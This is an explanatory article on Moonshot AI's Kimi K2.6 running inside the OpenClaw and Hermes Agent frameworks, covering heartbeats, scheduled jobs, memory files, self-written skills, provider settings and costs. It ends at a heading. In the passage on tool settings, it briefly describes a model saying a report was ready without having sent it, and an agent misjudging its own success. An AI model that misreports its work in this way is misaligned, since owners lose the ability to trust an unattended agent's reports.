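# Kimi K2.6 in proactive agent frameworks and Claw Groups

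## What Moonshot released in April 2026

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, an Alibaba-backed company in Beijing. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026 (Yicai Global, 2026) and made its weights free for anyone to download. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, is mostly about programming. Two shorter passages near the end cover programs that run a model around the clock and a shared workspace where K2.6 assigns jobs to other people's AI agents.

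Moonshot claimed that K2.6 performs strongly in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, free software that turns a language model into an always-on assistant with access to its user's apps and files. Its main example was a K2.6 agent that operated on its own for five days, used by the Moonshot team that runs the company's systems for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

Moonshot released the shared workspace, called Claw Groups, as a research preview. The company uses "Claw" to mean one running agent, usually an OpenClaw installation. Users can add agents from any device, running any model, and people can take part too. K2.6 coordinates the work by matching tasks to agents and reassigning a task when an agent fails or stalls.

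### Models, agents and frameworks

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text, both in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chatbot program adds little to this. When the user types a message, the program sends the conversation so far to the model, the model produces a reply, and nothing more happens until the user types again.

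An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software gives the model a list of tools, such as a command line, a web search or a file reader, and the model can respond with a tool call, which is a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and sends the result back to the model along with the record of earlier steps, and the model then makes another call or finishes. If a user asks why a website is down, the agent might read the server's log with one call, find that the disk is full, delete old files with another call and then load the page to check, all without further input from the user.

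The record grows with every call, but it has to fit in the context window, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. When the record no longer fits, the software has to drop or summarise some of it. In several of its own benchmark tests, Moonshot crudely kept only the latest round of tool messages once the record passed a threshold. That may be enough for a research question with a single answer, but an agent that should remember on Thursday what it promised on Monday needs notes stored outside the record.

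The agent framework stores those notes. It is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, schedules and message channels. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are frameworks, not models. The user chooses which model the framework sends requests to, so the same OpenClaw installation can run on K2.6 one week and on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic the next. A result for "K2.6 in OpenClaw" therefore reflects both the model and the framework.

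A proactive agent starts work on a schedule or in response to an event, as well as when a user sends a message. The framework triggers the model through periodic check-ins (heartbeats) and scheduled jobs, and the model receives each trigger as text. The model then has to judge whether anything needs doing and, if so, do it reliably without supervision.

### The model

K2.6 has about one trillion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token. The specification that comes with the download, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, lists 384 experts, of which the model selects eight for each token, plus one shared expert. The model uses about 32 billion parameters at a time, about 3% of the total, which limits the computation per token, but a machine still has to hold or fetch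 all one trillion. The context window is 262,144 tokens, listed as 256K, and the model accepts text, images and video.

Few people will run such a model at home. K2.6 has the same architecture as its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, whose files came to 595 gigabytes even though Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) expected K2.5 to need two $10,000 Mac Studios. He also noted that one enthusiast had run it on a single Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, but at about 1.7 tokens per second, which is far too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. So when someone runs an OpenClaw agent with K2.6 "on their own machine", the framework is usually on that machine and the model is in a data centre.

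Moonshot describes the release as open source. It uses a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*, the modification requires a commercial product to visibly credit "Kimi K2.6" in its interface once it passes 100 million users a month or earns over $20 million a month. Almost no users are large enough for this to affect them. Willison objected to the same clause when it first appeared with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and called that model open weights but not open source because the clause fails the Open Source Initiative's definition.

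The gap in what Moonshot has disclosed matters more. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Because the architecture did not change from K2.5, any improvement in the model itself presumably comes from the training, which is the part Moonshot kept to itself. Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the company trained K2.6 on records of OpenClaw sessions, or on tasks much like the ones in its own agent tests. (K2.6 is also no longer Moonshot's newest model; Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.)

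### Where OpenClaw and Hermes Agent came from

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. According to his post on the OpenClaw site, it was first called "WhatsApp Relay" and then Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. The press mostly called it Clawdbot. On 27 January 2026 he renamed it Moltbot, a reference to lobsters molting, and three days later he changed the name to OpenClaw. The release under that name also added support for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released that week.

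OpenClaw's popularity grew very quickly, mostly before K2.6 came out. The usual measure is the number of stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, so the count reflects interest but is weak evidence of how many people run the program. Steinberger reported over 100,000 stars at the end of January, and Willison (2026) put the figure at 196,000 on 15 February. On 17 April, three days before K2.6's release, OpenClaw's GitHub page showed 359,370. By 26 August the count had reached only about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, which calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

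By then Steinberger worked for OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, which had hired him in mid-February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation, with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The code stayed under the MIT licence and continued to work with models from many companies, including Moonshot's.

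Hermes Agent comes from Nous Research, which also develops open models, several of them named Hermes. The "Hermes" in Moonshot's launch post is the agent framework. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* dates the release to 25 February 2026, but Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the code repository to 22 July 2025. Ecosyste.ms recorded 44,612 stars on 10 April, about an eighth of OpenClaw's count a week later. Hermes Agent then narrowed the gap considerably, reaching 258,400 stars by 29 October according to Star History's *NousResearch/hermes-agent* (2026).

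Both frameworks connect a model to chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and both can run on a laptop or a rented server. In *The agent that grows with you*, Nous Research emphasizes that its framework, Hermes Agent, learns as it works. When the agent solves a hard problem, it saves instructions in a file called a skill, which it loads for similar tasks. K2.6 worked in Hermes Agent from the day the model was released (Latent Space, 2026).

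### Why a model maker wants to be the model inside

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, which means more revenue for companies that sell model access by the token. The framework sends the record back to the model with every tool call, so once the record reaches 100,000 tokens, fifty more calls will send at least five million input tokens, for what the user may think of as one errand. For K2.6, Moonshot charges $0.95 per million input tokens, $0.16 per million input tokens cached from an earlier request, and $4.00 per million output tokens. Input for the fifty calls would cost about $4.75 at the full rate, or about $0.80 if nearly all of it were cached, and an agent that runs day and night would incur such costs repeatedly.

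This makes price a selling point, and Moonshot's prices were low. IAPS's *Kimi Claw*, a memo from a US think tank that regards the service as a security risk, put K2.5's price at about one-eighth that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. K2.6 costs more than K2.5, but still only about a fifth as much as Opus 4.6 for input and a sixth as much for output. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* also connects the expense of running agents to the market share Chinese companies stand to gain.

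Moonshot had already seen some of that demand. K2.5 ranked second in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access models from many companies, with 4.02 trillion tokens, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) attributes the surge in Chinese models on OpenRouter to OpenClaw, and adds that K2.5 earned more in 20 days than Moonshot did in all of 2025. By early March, the company's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this money came from OpenClaw, because K2.5 appeared in the same week as the OpenClaw name and these figures don't separate demand for a good new model from the craze for agents.

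In mid-February, the company also began selling the framework as a service with Kimi Claw, which hosts an OpenClaw agent for a subscriber. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Claw* (2026) presents this as more convenient than a local agent because the hosted agent keeps running when its owner closes the laptop. TechNode's *OpenClaw sparks boom as Chinese firms race into the AI agent era* (2026) credits Kimi Claw with a large influx of users and with helping Moonshot's overseas revenue overtake its domestic revenue for the first time. Fortune (2026) listed Tencent's WorkBuddy and MiniMax's MaxClaw among the rival products, and China's biggest cloud providers had all adopted OpenClaw or a spinoff within weeks.

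Moonshot AI's *Deploy OpenClaw in seconds* shows that the company later included K2.6 with its hosted agents. A claim that K2.6 runs OpenClaw well therefore also promotes a Moonshot subscription. The claim may still be true, but this is a reason to look for measurements from other sources.

### Hours, steps and days

Moonshot's launch post uses the number 4,000 for three different things: the tool calls in one coding run, the lines of code changed in another, and the maximum number of steps in a product called Agent Swarm. Press coverage has confused these figures. Only the five-day run is about a proactive agent.

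In the 12-hour run, K2.6 downloaded a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, onto a Mac and wrote software in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run it. Over more than 12 hours, 14 rounds of revision and 4,000 tool calls, K2.6 raised the model's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second. Moonshot reported that the final speed was about 20% faster than LM Studio, a popular program for running language models.

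In the 13-hour run, K2.6 reworked exchange-core, an eight-year-old open-source engine that matches buy and sell orders for a financial exchange. It tried 12 optimisation strategies, made over 1,000 tool calls and changed more than 4,000 lines. As part of this work, it studied profiles of the engine's processor and memory use and reduced the number of parallel threads. One measure of throughput rose from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions per second, and another from 1.23 to 2.86 million.

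These are substantial pieces of engineering if they went as Moonshot described. They also show that the model can keep working after its record outgrows the context window. Fitting 4,000 calls into 262,144 tokens would leave about 65 tokens per call, much less than a command and its output normally take, so the software must have discarded or condensed earlier material. But each job had one fixed goal and a number that showed whether each change had helped, and managing someone's inbox has no such measure. Moonshot also chose both examples and did not report how many other attempts it made.

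In Agent Swarm, one model splits a task among sub-agents that it creates and directs. K2.6 raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, from 100 and 1,500 in K2.5. The Decoder described the 300 sub-agents as "each taking 4,000 steps", which would total 1.2 million. But Moonshot described K2.5's limit as up to 100 sub-agents across up to 1,500 tool calls, which suggests that the 4,000 is also a total for the whole swarm. That would average about 13 steps per sub-agent if all 300 were used. These limits don't show how long a swarm can run.

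In the five-day run, the agent handled monitoring, incident response and system operations. The published evidence is an anonymised worklog, and Moonshot has not said that the run used a swarm. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* describes K2.6 as built for a coding loop that can last for days, but the longest coding run in the launch post took 13 hours. Five days of operations work differs from five days of coding because an agent monitoring systems may spend much of its time waiting for something to break.

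## How OpenClaw and Hermes Agent work without being prompted

A proactive agent needs a program that stays on. In OpenClaw this is the Gateway, which runs on the user's computer or on a server, holds the connections to chat apps, keeps the schedule and calls the model. Hermes Agent has a gateway too. Both send triggers to the model where the user's message would normally go.

When Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026, OpenClaw's main timer was the heartbeat. OpenClaw has since merged heartbeats into its scheduler, but the replacement does much the same job.

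### One heartbeat in OpenClaw

By default the Gateway started a heartbeat every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who logged in through an Anthropic account. According to OpenClaw's April 2026 documentation, the Gateway didn't always call the model when a heartbeat was due. Owners could restrict heartbeats to certain hours, such as 9:00 to 22:00. If the agent was busy with other work, the Gateway skipped the run and tried again later. To avoid paying for an unnecessary call, it also skipped the run if HEARTBEAT.md, a short checklist in the agent's folder, contained only blank lines and headings. If the file didn't exist, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do.

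The checklist is plain text. OpenClaw's example has the agent scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing when a task is blocked. The owner can give each item its own interval, such as 30 minutes for email and two hours for the calendar. The Gateway then sends only the items that are due and skips the run when none are.

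If nothing stops the run, the Gateway sends a fixed prompt to the model along with the agent's main conversation. The prompt instructs the model to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and not "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." If nothing needs attention, the model should reply HEARTBEAT_OK.

From there the heartbeat is an ordinary agent loop. The model might make one tool call to read the checklist, another to list the unread mail, and a third to open a message from an airline. If the airline has moved tonight's flight forward by three hours, the model should write a short alert. If the message is an advertisement, it should reply HEARTBEAT_OK and stop.

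When the Gateway finds HEARTBEAT_OK at the start or end of a reply, it removes the marker and discards the remaining text if it is no longer than 300 characters. This lets the model add a stray sentence without bothering the user. But if the model writes a brief, genuine alert about the flight and mistakenly adds HEARTBEAT_OK at the end, the Gateway discards the alert too. By May, OpenClaw had given models a cleaner way to answer, through a tool with a separate yes-or-no field for whether to notify the user.

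In April the default delivery target was "none", so an alert that passed the filter stayed in the agent's main session until the owner chose a chat app for it.

The timer, the checks and the filter are ordinary code and work the same way with any model. Moonshot's claim that K2.6 performs strongly in OpenClaw is about how well the model reads the checklist, makes the right tool calls, judges what is urgent and uses the marker correctly, up to 48 times a day. Sending the full conversation with each heartbeat takes around 100,000 tokens by OpenClaw's estimate, which costs about ten cents at K2.6's full input price. The owner can instead run heartbeats in a fresh session, which cuts this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, but then the model can't see the earlier conversation.

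A heartbeat can also start early if another program sends the Gateway an event, such as the arrival of an email, and requests an immediate run. The agent then responds within moments instead of waiting up to half an hour for the timer.

### Scheduled jobs

OpenClaw has scheduled jobs, also known as cron jobs after the Unix scheduler, for tasks that need to run at a set time. A heartbeat is a poor way to deliver a report at 7:00, because its timer might run out at 6:48 and again at 7:18. Each job stores a time, a prompt and usually a place to send the result. One example in OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* is a "Morning brief" that runs at 7:00 Los Angeles time, summarises overnight updates and posts them in a Slack channel. OpenClaw's *Automation*, an overview from May 2026, recommended checking an inbox every half hour with a heartbeat, which could combine the inbox with other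 checks in one turn.

| | Heartbeat | Scheduled job |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | About every 30 minutes | An exact time, a fixed interval or a single occasion |
| Session | The agent's main session | Usually a fresh session for each run |
| Shared history | The main conversation | None, unless the owner chooses a lasting session |
| Entry in the task list | Never | Always |
| Example | Look for urgent email | Post a summary at 7:00 |

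The difference in shared history has the larger practical effect. If the user writes at 9:00 that the flight is already sorted out, the 9:30 heartbeat includes that message, so the model can avoid bringing up the flight again. A job in a fresh session doesn't include the message and will report the flight again unless the agent has recorded the update somewhere. But the job costs less, keeps routine output out of the main chat and can use a different model.

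The owner can also put a job in the main session, where it reaches the model through a heartbeat, or in a named session that keeps its history between runs. OpenClaw's example of a named session is a project monitor that runs every five minutes and updates a running log.

### What carries over from one day to the next

A heartbeat every half hour adds up to 336 runs a week, enough to eventually overfill any model's context window. OpenClaw uses several kinds of storage to deal with this, but it loses some information at nearly every step.

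The session record is a transcript on disk, which the Gateway feeds back to the model. Depending on the settings, a session expires after a day or after a period without messages, and heartbeats don't count as messages. If the owner goes away for the weekend, the agent may well start Monday with an empty record even though it has been running the whole time.

When a session approaches the model's context limit, OpenClaw summarises the older turns and keeps the recent ones in full, which it calls compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the complete history stays on disk, but the model sees only the summary of the older turns. Just before compaction, the Gateway runs a silent turn that reminds the model to save anything important to its memory files. OpenClaw explains that the model normally replies NO_REPLY, so the user never sees the exchange.

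The memory files are also plain text. OpenClaw's *Memory* describes a log file for each day and an optional MEMORY.md file for lasting facts and preferences. At the start of a session, the agent reads the logs for today and yesterday. Anything the model did not write to disk is lost once it leaves the model's context.

If a user asks on Monday for a reminder on Thursday to chase an unpaid invoice, the agent might record the request only in Monday's log. A new session on Thursday will load the logs for Wednesday and Thursday, which don't contain the request. The agent can search older notes, but it would need a reason to do so. Putting the request in MEMORY.md would be better, and creating a scheduled job for Thursday would be better still, because the job doesn't depend on the request being in the model's context.

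Instructions have the same problem. In *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, VelvetShark, a maintainer of the project, advises users to put lasting rules in files because rules typed into the chat don't survive compaction. If a user writes "never email clients without asking me" on Monday, the model might be working from a summary that omits it by Wednesday. VelvetShark adds that a rule in a file is still only a prompt, and that real safety requires limits on the agent's tools and permissions.

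Longer work runs outside the main conversation as a background task. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Background tasks* described a database on disk that recorded whether each task was waiting, running or finished. When a task ended, the Gateway could notify the user directly or trigger a heartbeat so that the main agent could pick up the result. The agent therefore did not have to keep checking whether the task was done. If the session behind a task disappeared for more than five minutes, the Gateway marked the task "lost", which alerted the owner to the failure but did not restart the work.

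Schedules survive a restart because the Gateway keeps them on disk. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, also from May, explains that when the Gateway restarts, it slightly delays overdue jobs with fresh sessions so that the chat apps can connect first. Work that was half finished when the Gateway restarted is harder to recover. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2, from September, list resuming "eligible interrupted tasks" as an improvement, so owners in April probably had to restart more of this work themselves.

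### How Hermes Agent does it

Hermes Agent's scheduled jobs resemble OpenClaw's. Each runs in a fresh session with no memory of the chat, so the prompt has to include everything the agent needs. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* gives the example of watching a web page for changes. A short Python script fetches the page and compares it with the previous copy, then the framework passes the script's output to the model, which decides whether the change is worth reporting. This division of labour is sensible because a script compares pages more reliably than a language model and uses less compute.

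Hermes Agent can also keep working towards a goal without a timer. The user states the goal, and after each response a second model checks whether the agent has reached it. If not, the agent continues until a check finds that it has reached the goal or it hits a maximum number of turns.

Hermes Agent probably did not have heartbeats when K2.6 came out. Nous Research's documentation index from May 2026 lists scheduled jobs, persistent goals and triggers from outside services, but no heartbeats. By November, Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* described a command that repeats one instruction in the current conversation at intervals of a minute or more.

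In the example there, a user asks the agent to check every 15 minutes whether the automated tests on a code change have finished. At the first check, the agent runs one command, finds that 14 of 37 tests are complete, and posts a message saying so and that there is nothing to report yet. OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT_OK was meant to prevent this kind of message. Hermes Agent has a similar marker for silence, but it works only in chat apps.

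A Hermes heartbeat fires only when the conversation is idle, and a waiting message from the user always goes first. If the agent was busy or the program was off for several intervals, the heartbeat fires once when it can, rather than once for each missed interval. The gateway restores active heartbeats after a restart. In a chat app, resetting the conversation or switching to another one permanently clears the heartbeat.

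Hermes Agent keeps two memory files that it adds to every prompt, one about the user's preferences and the other about workflows and lessons learned. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* (May 2026), the agent checks whether a note is too vague or repeats an existing one before adding it. If the note would push the file over a set length, the agent merges related entries. It can also search a database of its past conversations, and like OpenClaw it summarises old messages when a prompt becomes too long. Nous Research says the framework also periodically nudges the model to save what it has learned.

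### Skills that the agent writes itself

The most distinctive part of Hermes Agent is its skills, which are files where the agent saves the steps for a task. It writes one when it has worked on a problem for a long time, or fixed an error, and concludes that it succeeded. For example, it might take forty tool calls to work out how to export invoices from an accounting site that keeps logging it out. If the agent saves the steps that worked, a scheduled job that needs the invoices next month can load them instead of working everything out again. Skills are especially useful for scheduled jobs because each job starts with no memory of the last.

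Such an agent would otherwise accumulate many skill files, some of them near-duplicates. A background program called Curator therefore moves any skill the agent has not used for more than 90 days to an archive folder. It also has a language model decide whether to keep each skill, merge it with others or archive it. Curator would keep the monthly invoice skill, and if the agent had written a separate one for each client, it might combine them. By the next season, it would probably have archived a skill for booking one particular conference.

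The agent itself decides whether it succeeded, which is a weak point. If the export left out half the invoices and the agent didn't notice, it would save a faulty procedure and follow it every month. The 90-day rule wouldn't help, because it removes only skills that the agent has stopped using. Only the model's review or an attentive user could catch the error. Nous Research describes Hermes Agent as becoming more capable the longer it runs. The files show that it collects instructions, but how much better it gets would have to be measured separately.

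### Where the designs differ

Kimi's *Hermes vs OpenClaw*, a comparison on Moonshot's product site, recommends Hermes Agent for users who want an agent that improves its working methods, and OpenClaw for those who want to run AI across many apps, devices and accounts. That was a fair summary in the spring, when OpenClaw drew on a very large library of skills from its users, while Hermes Agent had a smaller library and wrote more of its own skills.

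The gap has narrowed since then. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, changed nearly every part of the program, including memory, skills and scheduling, according to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, written for the OpenClaw Foundation (Rudolph, 2026). *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent*, a post on the software vendor Composio's blog, lists automatic skill learning among the additions (Shrijal, 2026).

Memory limits are another difference. According to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, lin-guanguo's notes from reading the code in March, OpenClaw never gives entries in MEMORY.md less weight as they age. Hermes Agent has a length limit that forces the agent to condense its entries from time to time. This keeps the prompt short, but each merge may lose a detail that turns out to matter.

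OpenClaw's heartbeat belonged to the agent and was on by default, so a new installation began looking for things to do within half an hour. A Hermes heartbeat belongs to one conversation and exists only if the user asks for it. OpenClaw's approach will probably suit users who want an assistant that notices things without being asked, but it may not suit those who pay for every token.

### OpenClaw's move to automation jobs

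By November 2026, OpenClaw no longer had heartbeats as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that each heartbeat becomes an automation job, the current name for a scheduled job. OpenClaw's August documentation still treated the two separately, so the change came in the autumn. The old "cron" commands still work as an alias, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*.

A new user would hardly notice the change. Setup creates one job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation and waits until the agent is idle. But the Gateway no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md, so an owner who edits that file, following a guide from April, will see no effect. The checklist is now in a private note attached to the job, called its scratch. An upgrade tool named Doctor copies the old checklist there, but it handles only the formats that OpenClaw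 used from July 2026 onwards. The model now replies NO_REPLY when there is nothing to report.

Owners now have a record of each check. In April, a heartbeat left no entry in the task list, so an owner had to look through the session transcript to find out whether the 3:00 check had run. Every automation job has its own history, schedule and delivery settings. The new default job also sends its alerts to the owner in a direct message. Previously, the default was to send them nowhere. A finished background process can now return its result to the conversation that started it without a periodic check.

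They also lose two safeguards. OpenClaw removed the heartbeat's suppression of duplicate messages, so the same alert can now arrive repeatedly. It also removed the rule that skipped a run when there was nowhere to deliver the result, so a badly configured job can keep using tokens on messages nobody receives.

The change fits a wider move towards explicit instructions. In May, OpenClaw had an optional feature that inferred follow-ups from ordinary conversation. If the user mentioned a job interview, for example, the agent might later ask how it went. Version 2026.8.1 removed the feature, and the November edition of OpenClaw's *Automation* advises owners to create a job with their own schedule and instructions. The same release cycle also removed the shared task list, leaving each part of the system to keep its own records. Such an agent still acts without a prompt, but its owner has decided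 more of what it will do and when.

### Where the loop breaks

The simplest failure is a run that never happens. The Gateway has to be on, so an agent on a laptop stops when the laptop goes to sleep. Time settings can cause subtler problems. OpenClaw reads a one-off time without a time zone as UTC, so a reminder meant for 16:00 in Los Angeles would arrive that morning. If an owner sets active hours from 08:00 to 08:00, intending to cover the whole day, the window has zero length and no heartbeats run.

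Outages can also cancel a reminder. In the April version, OpenClaw retried a failed one-off job three times, after 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, so a ten-minute outage at the model provider could outlast all three attempts. An invalid password or key disabled the job immediately. Recurring jobs stayed active after failures and waited up to an hour between attempts.

These failures are hard to notice because a working agent is usually silent too. If the owner hears nothing all afternoon, either nothing urgent came up or the Gateway crashed at noon. OpenClaw's April version had an option to show every HEARTBEAT_OK in the chat, which let the owner tell the difference but added up to 48 routine messages a day.

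A scheduled job can run without doing its work. Models occasionally reply with something like "on it" and then stop, which is harmless in a chat but useless in an unattended job. In jobs with fresh sessions, OpenClaw checks for such replies and prompts the model once more for the actual result. Permissions can also stop the work. OpenClaw's August 2026 review of its rival's code found that Hermes Agent's scheduled jobs by default block any command that needs approval, since nobody is there to approve it.

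One cause of repeated alerts is running each check in a fresh session, which has no record of a warning the agent sent half an hour earlier. This setting saves the most tokens but makes repetition more likely. Schedules can also trigger extra runs. For example, an owner may want a job to run at 9:00 on the 15th only if that day is a Monday, but write a rule that OpenClaw interprets as every 15th and every Monday. The job then runs five or six times a month.

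Crashes make this problem harder, because the framework must risk either repeating an action or missing it. In OpenClaw's April design, a timed checklist item counted as done only after the run finished normally, so if the run failed after the agent sent an email, the agent might send it again at the next heartbeat. Hermes Agent counts a heartbeat as soon as the agent starts on it, even if the run fails, so the instruction waits for the next interval. This is safer for sending invoices, where an immediate retry could send duplicates, but worse for monitoring a server, where a failed check leaves a gap until the next interval.

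Outdated memory is harder to notice than a missed run. A note that a colleague is on leave until March stays in MEMORY.md in April unless someone removes it, and a skill for a website may stop working when the site changes its layout. The agent can correct its own files, but only if it notices they are wrong. OpenClaw's prompt discouraged the model from reviving tasks from old conversations. That helps with old chat messages but not with an outdated checklist, because the prompt also instructed the model to follow the checklist strictly.

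Finally, trying to save money on heartbeats can overflow the context window. Some owners run heartbeats on a small local model, perhaps with a 32,000-token window, and keep a larger model for conversation. In April, OpenClaw warned that a heartbeat could leave the main session on the small model. When the user next wrote, the Gateway would send a long conversation to a model that couldn't hold it. K2.6's window is eight times as large, so it would take longer to fill, but if every heartbeat included the full history, K2.6 would still eventually have to rely on summaries.

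## Running Kimi K2.6 inside the frameworks

OpenClaw supported K2.6 from the day Moonshot released the model. According to an unofficial change log, Realvco's *v2026.4.20* (2026), the OpenClaw version of that date made K2.6 the default in its Moonshot setup for conversation, web search and media. Support here means only that each framework has a provider entry, a short record of where to send requests for Kimi models and how to format them.

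### What the provider entry does

A program reaches a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a web address that accepts requests in a fixed format. Moonshot's API accepts OpenAI's format, so switching an agent from an OpenAI model to K2.6 takes little more than changing the address, the model name and the key, the secret string that identifies the account to charge.

In Moonshot AI's guide *Hermes API Integration* (2026), published four days after the model's release, the user picks Kimi from Hermes Agent's list of providers, selects K2.6 and pastes in an API key. If the Hermes installer finds OpenClaw on the same machine, it offers to import the OpenClaw agent's workspace, skills and settings, so an OpenClaw user can try the model in both frameworks without starting over.

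OpenClaw's entry also stores facts such as the model's context limit and its prices, which OpenClaw uses to estimate a session's cost. The entry lists text and images as inputs but not video, which K2.6 also accepts. OpenClaw's setup page for this provider, *Moonshot AI*, suggests testing the connection by asking the model to reply with exactly "KIMI_LIVE_OK". A correct reply shows that the key and the address work, but it isn't evidence that K2.6 performs well in OpenClaw. K2.6's status as the default isn't evidence of that either, because it applies only to people who have already chosen Moonshot as their provider.

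### Ways to connect

The most direct route is Moonshot's own API. The user needs a funded account and an API key, and pays per token with no subscription. Moonshot's April guide recommended adding at least $20, which unlocked a tier with lower latency. The international and Chinese services have different addresses, and both frameworks list them separately.

The second route is a membership that includes Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding service. Members can use their quota in outside tools, but they need a different key from the one for the pay-per-token API, and OpenClaw treats the two services as separate providers. In one version of Hermes Agent, the menu item "Kimi / Kimi Coding Plan" covers both, so Moonshot tells users to check which address Hermes prints after they enter the key.

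In OpenClaw, the Kimi Code model is called "kimi-for-coding", a name that doesn't always refer to the same model. By November 2026 it referred to K2.8 Preview, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Configuration*, so an agent set up in the spring may have switched models without its owner changing any settings. A mistyped model name also selects K2.8 Preview, with thinking turned off, instead of producing an error. This is a bad way for an unattended agent to fail because it keeps working, possibly less well.

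Kimi Claw doesn't require a key. The subscriber clicks a button, waits a few minutes while Moonshot sets up OpenClaw on a cloud server, and then connects a chat app such as Telegram. In April this required the Allegretto plan or higher. According to Moonshot AI's *Product overview*, the model was "K2.6 Thinking", web search was already configured, and usage drew on the member's Kimi Code credits. People who already run OpenClaw can instead install a plugin and talk to their agent through Kimi, while the agent stays on their own machine. Moonshot has since introduced new plans, and its *Membership Subscription Benefits* lists a dedicated Kimi Claw from the Pro plan upwards. The Pro plan costs ¥159 a month when paid annually.

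Other companies can host K2.6 too, because the weights are public. Cloudflare (2026) offered it from launch day, and Hermes Agent can also reach it through Fireworks AI. Trilogy AI's *Kimi K2.6 Is the Open Model Release OpenClaw Users Were Waiting For* argues that the choice of host matters for agents because a congested host can end a run six hours in, however good the model is.

Finally, an owner can run the model on their own hardware and give the framework the server's address. This avoids charges per token, but few people have a fast enough machine. At the 1.7 tokens per second that K2.5 reached on a single Mac, a 500-token reply would take about five minutes and fifty would take more than four hours, not counting the time to read the input.

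| Route | What the user needs | Payment | K2.6 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot API | Account, key and balance | By the token | Existing users only, with retirement planned this month |
| Kimi Code | Membership and a separate key | Plan quota | No longer listed |
| Kimi Claw | A higher-tier membership | Plan credits | Still the default in August |
| Another host | Account and key with that host | Set by the host | Depends on the host |
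| Own hardware | About 600 GB of weights and a server | Hardware and power | Available |

### Settings that matter in long runs

K2.6 can write out its reasoning before it answers or calls a tool. Moonshot's API can only turn this thinking on or off. OpenClaw has several thinking levels, but for K2.6 every level except "off" turns thinking on. Reasoning counts as output, which costs $4.00 per million tokens. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning at every half-hourly heartbeat would add $0.96 over five days.

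Moonshot ran its K2.6 benchmarks with thinking on, as Trilogy AI points out, so the published scores don't show how the model performs with thinking off. An owner might still reasonably turn it off to save money on a check that nearly always finds nothing. Cloudflare's name for the setting differs from Moonshot's and changed between K2.5 and K2.6, so an owner who moves to another host should check that the setting still has an effect.

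A second setting, thinking.keep, controls whether the model can see its reasoning from earlier turns. With the value "all", it sees all of that reasoning. If the owner leaves the setting empty, Moonshot's servers apply their default. Suppose an agent investigating a slow website rules out the database because the slowdown began before the last database update. If the server drops that reasoning, the next turn still includes the commands and their results but not the conclusion, so the model may investigate the database again.

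Keeping all earlier reasoning adds input tokens to every later call and fills the context window sooner. It helps only within a session, so a scheduled job that starts a new session each morning can't use the previous day's reasoning.

A more awkward limitation is that, with thinking on, K2.6 only lets the framework leave tool use up to the model or forbid it. Many other models also let the framework require a tool call, either to a particular tool or to any tool the model picks. In May, OpenClaw handled this by letting K2.6 decide whether to call a tool whenever a workflow tried to require one. A workflow that required a call to a "send report" tool could then end with the model saying the report was ready, without sending it.

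The July version of OpenClaw's *Moonshot AI* describes a better compromise. If a workflow requires a particular tool, OpenClaw turns off thinking for that request so the tool still runs. If the workflow requires a tool but doesn't specify which, the model can again choose not to use any.

The last detail is the identifier on each tool call, which the result must also carry so that the model can match the two. Kimi's identifiers combine the tool's name with a number, as in "functions.read:0", and in May OpenClaw kept them unchanged so that conversations with many tool calls would continue to work. By June, it kept only the first use of each identifier and replaced later duplicates in both the calls and their results. Duplicates are presumably more common in long sessions, where the results of two file reads could otherwise end up with the same label. This shows that models can use a compatible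 format and still behave differently, though owners who use the built-in Moonshot provider don't have to do anything about it.

### What five days of heartbeats cost

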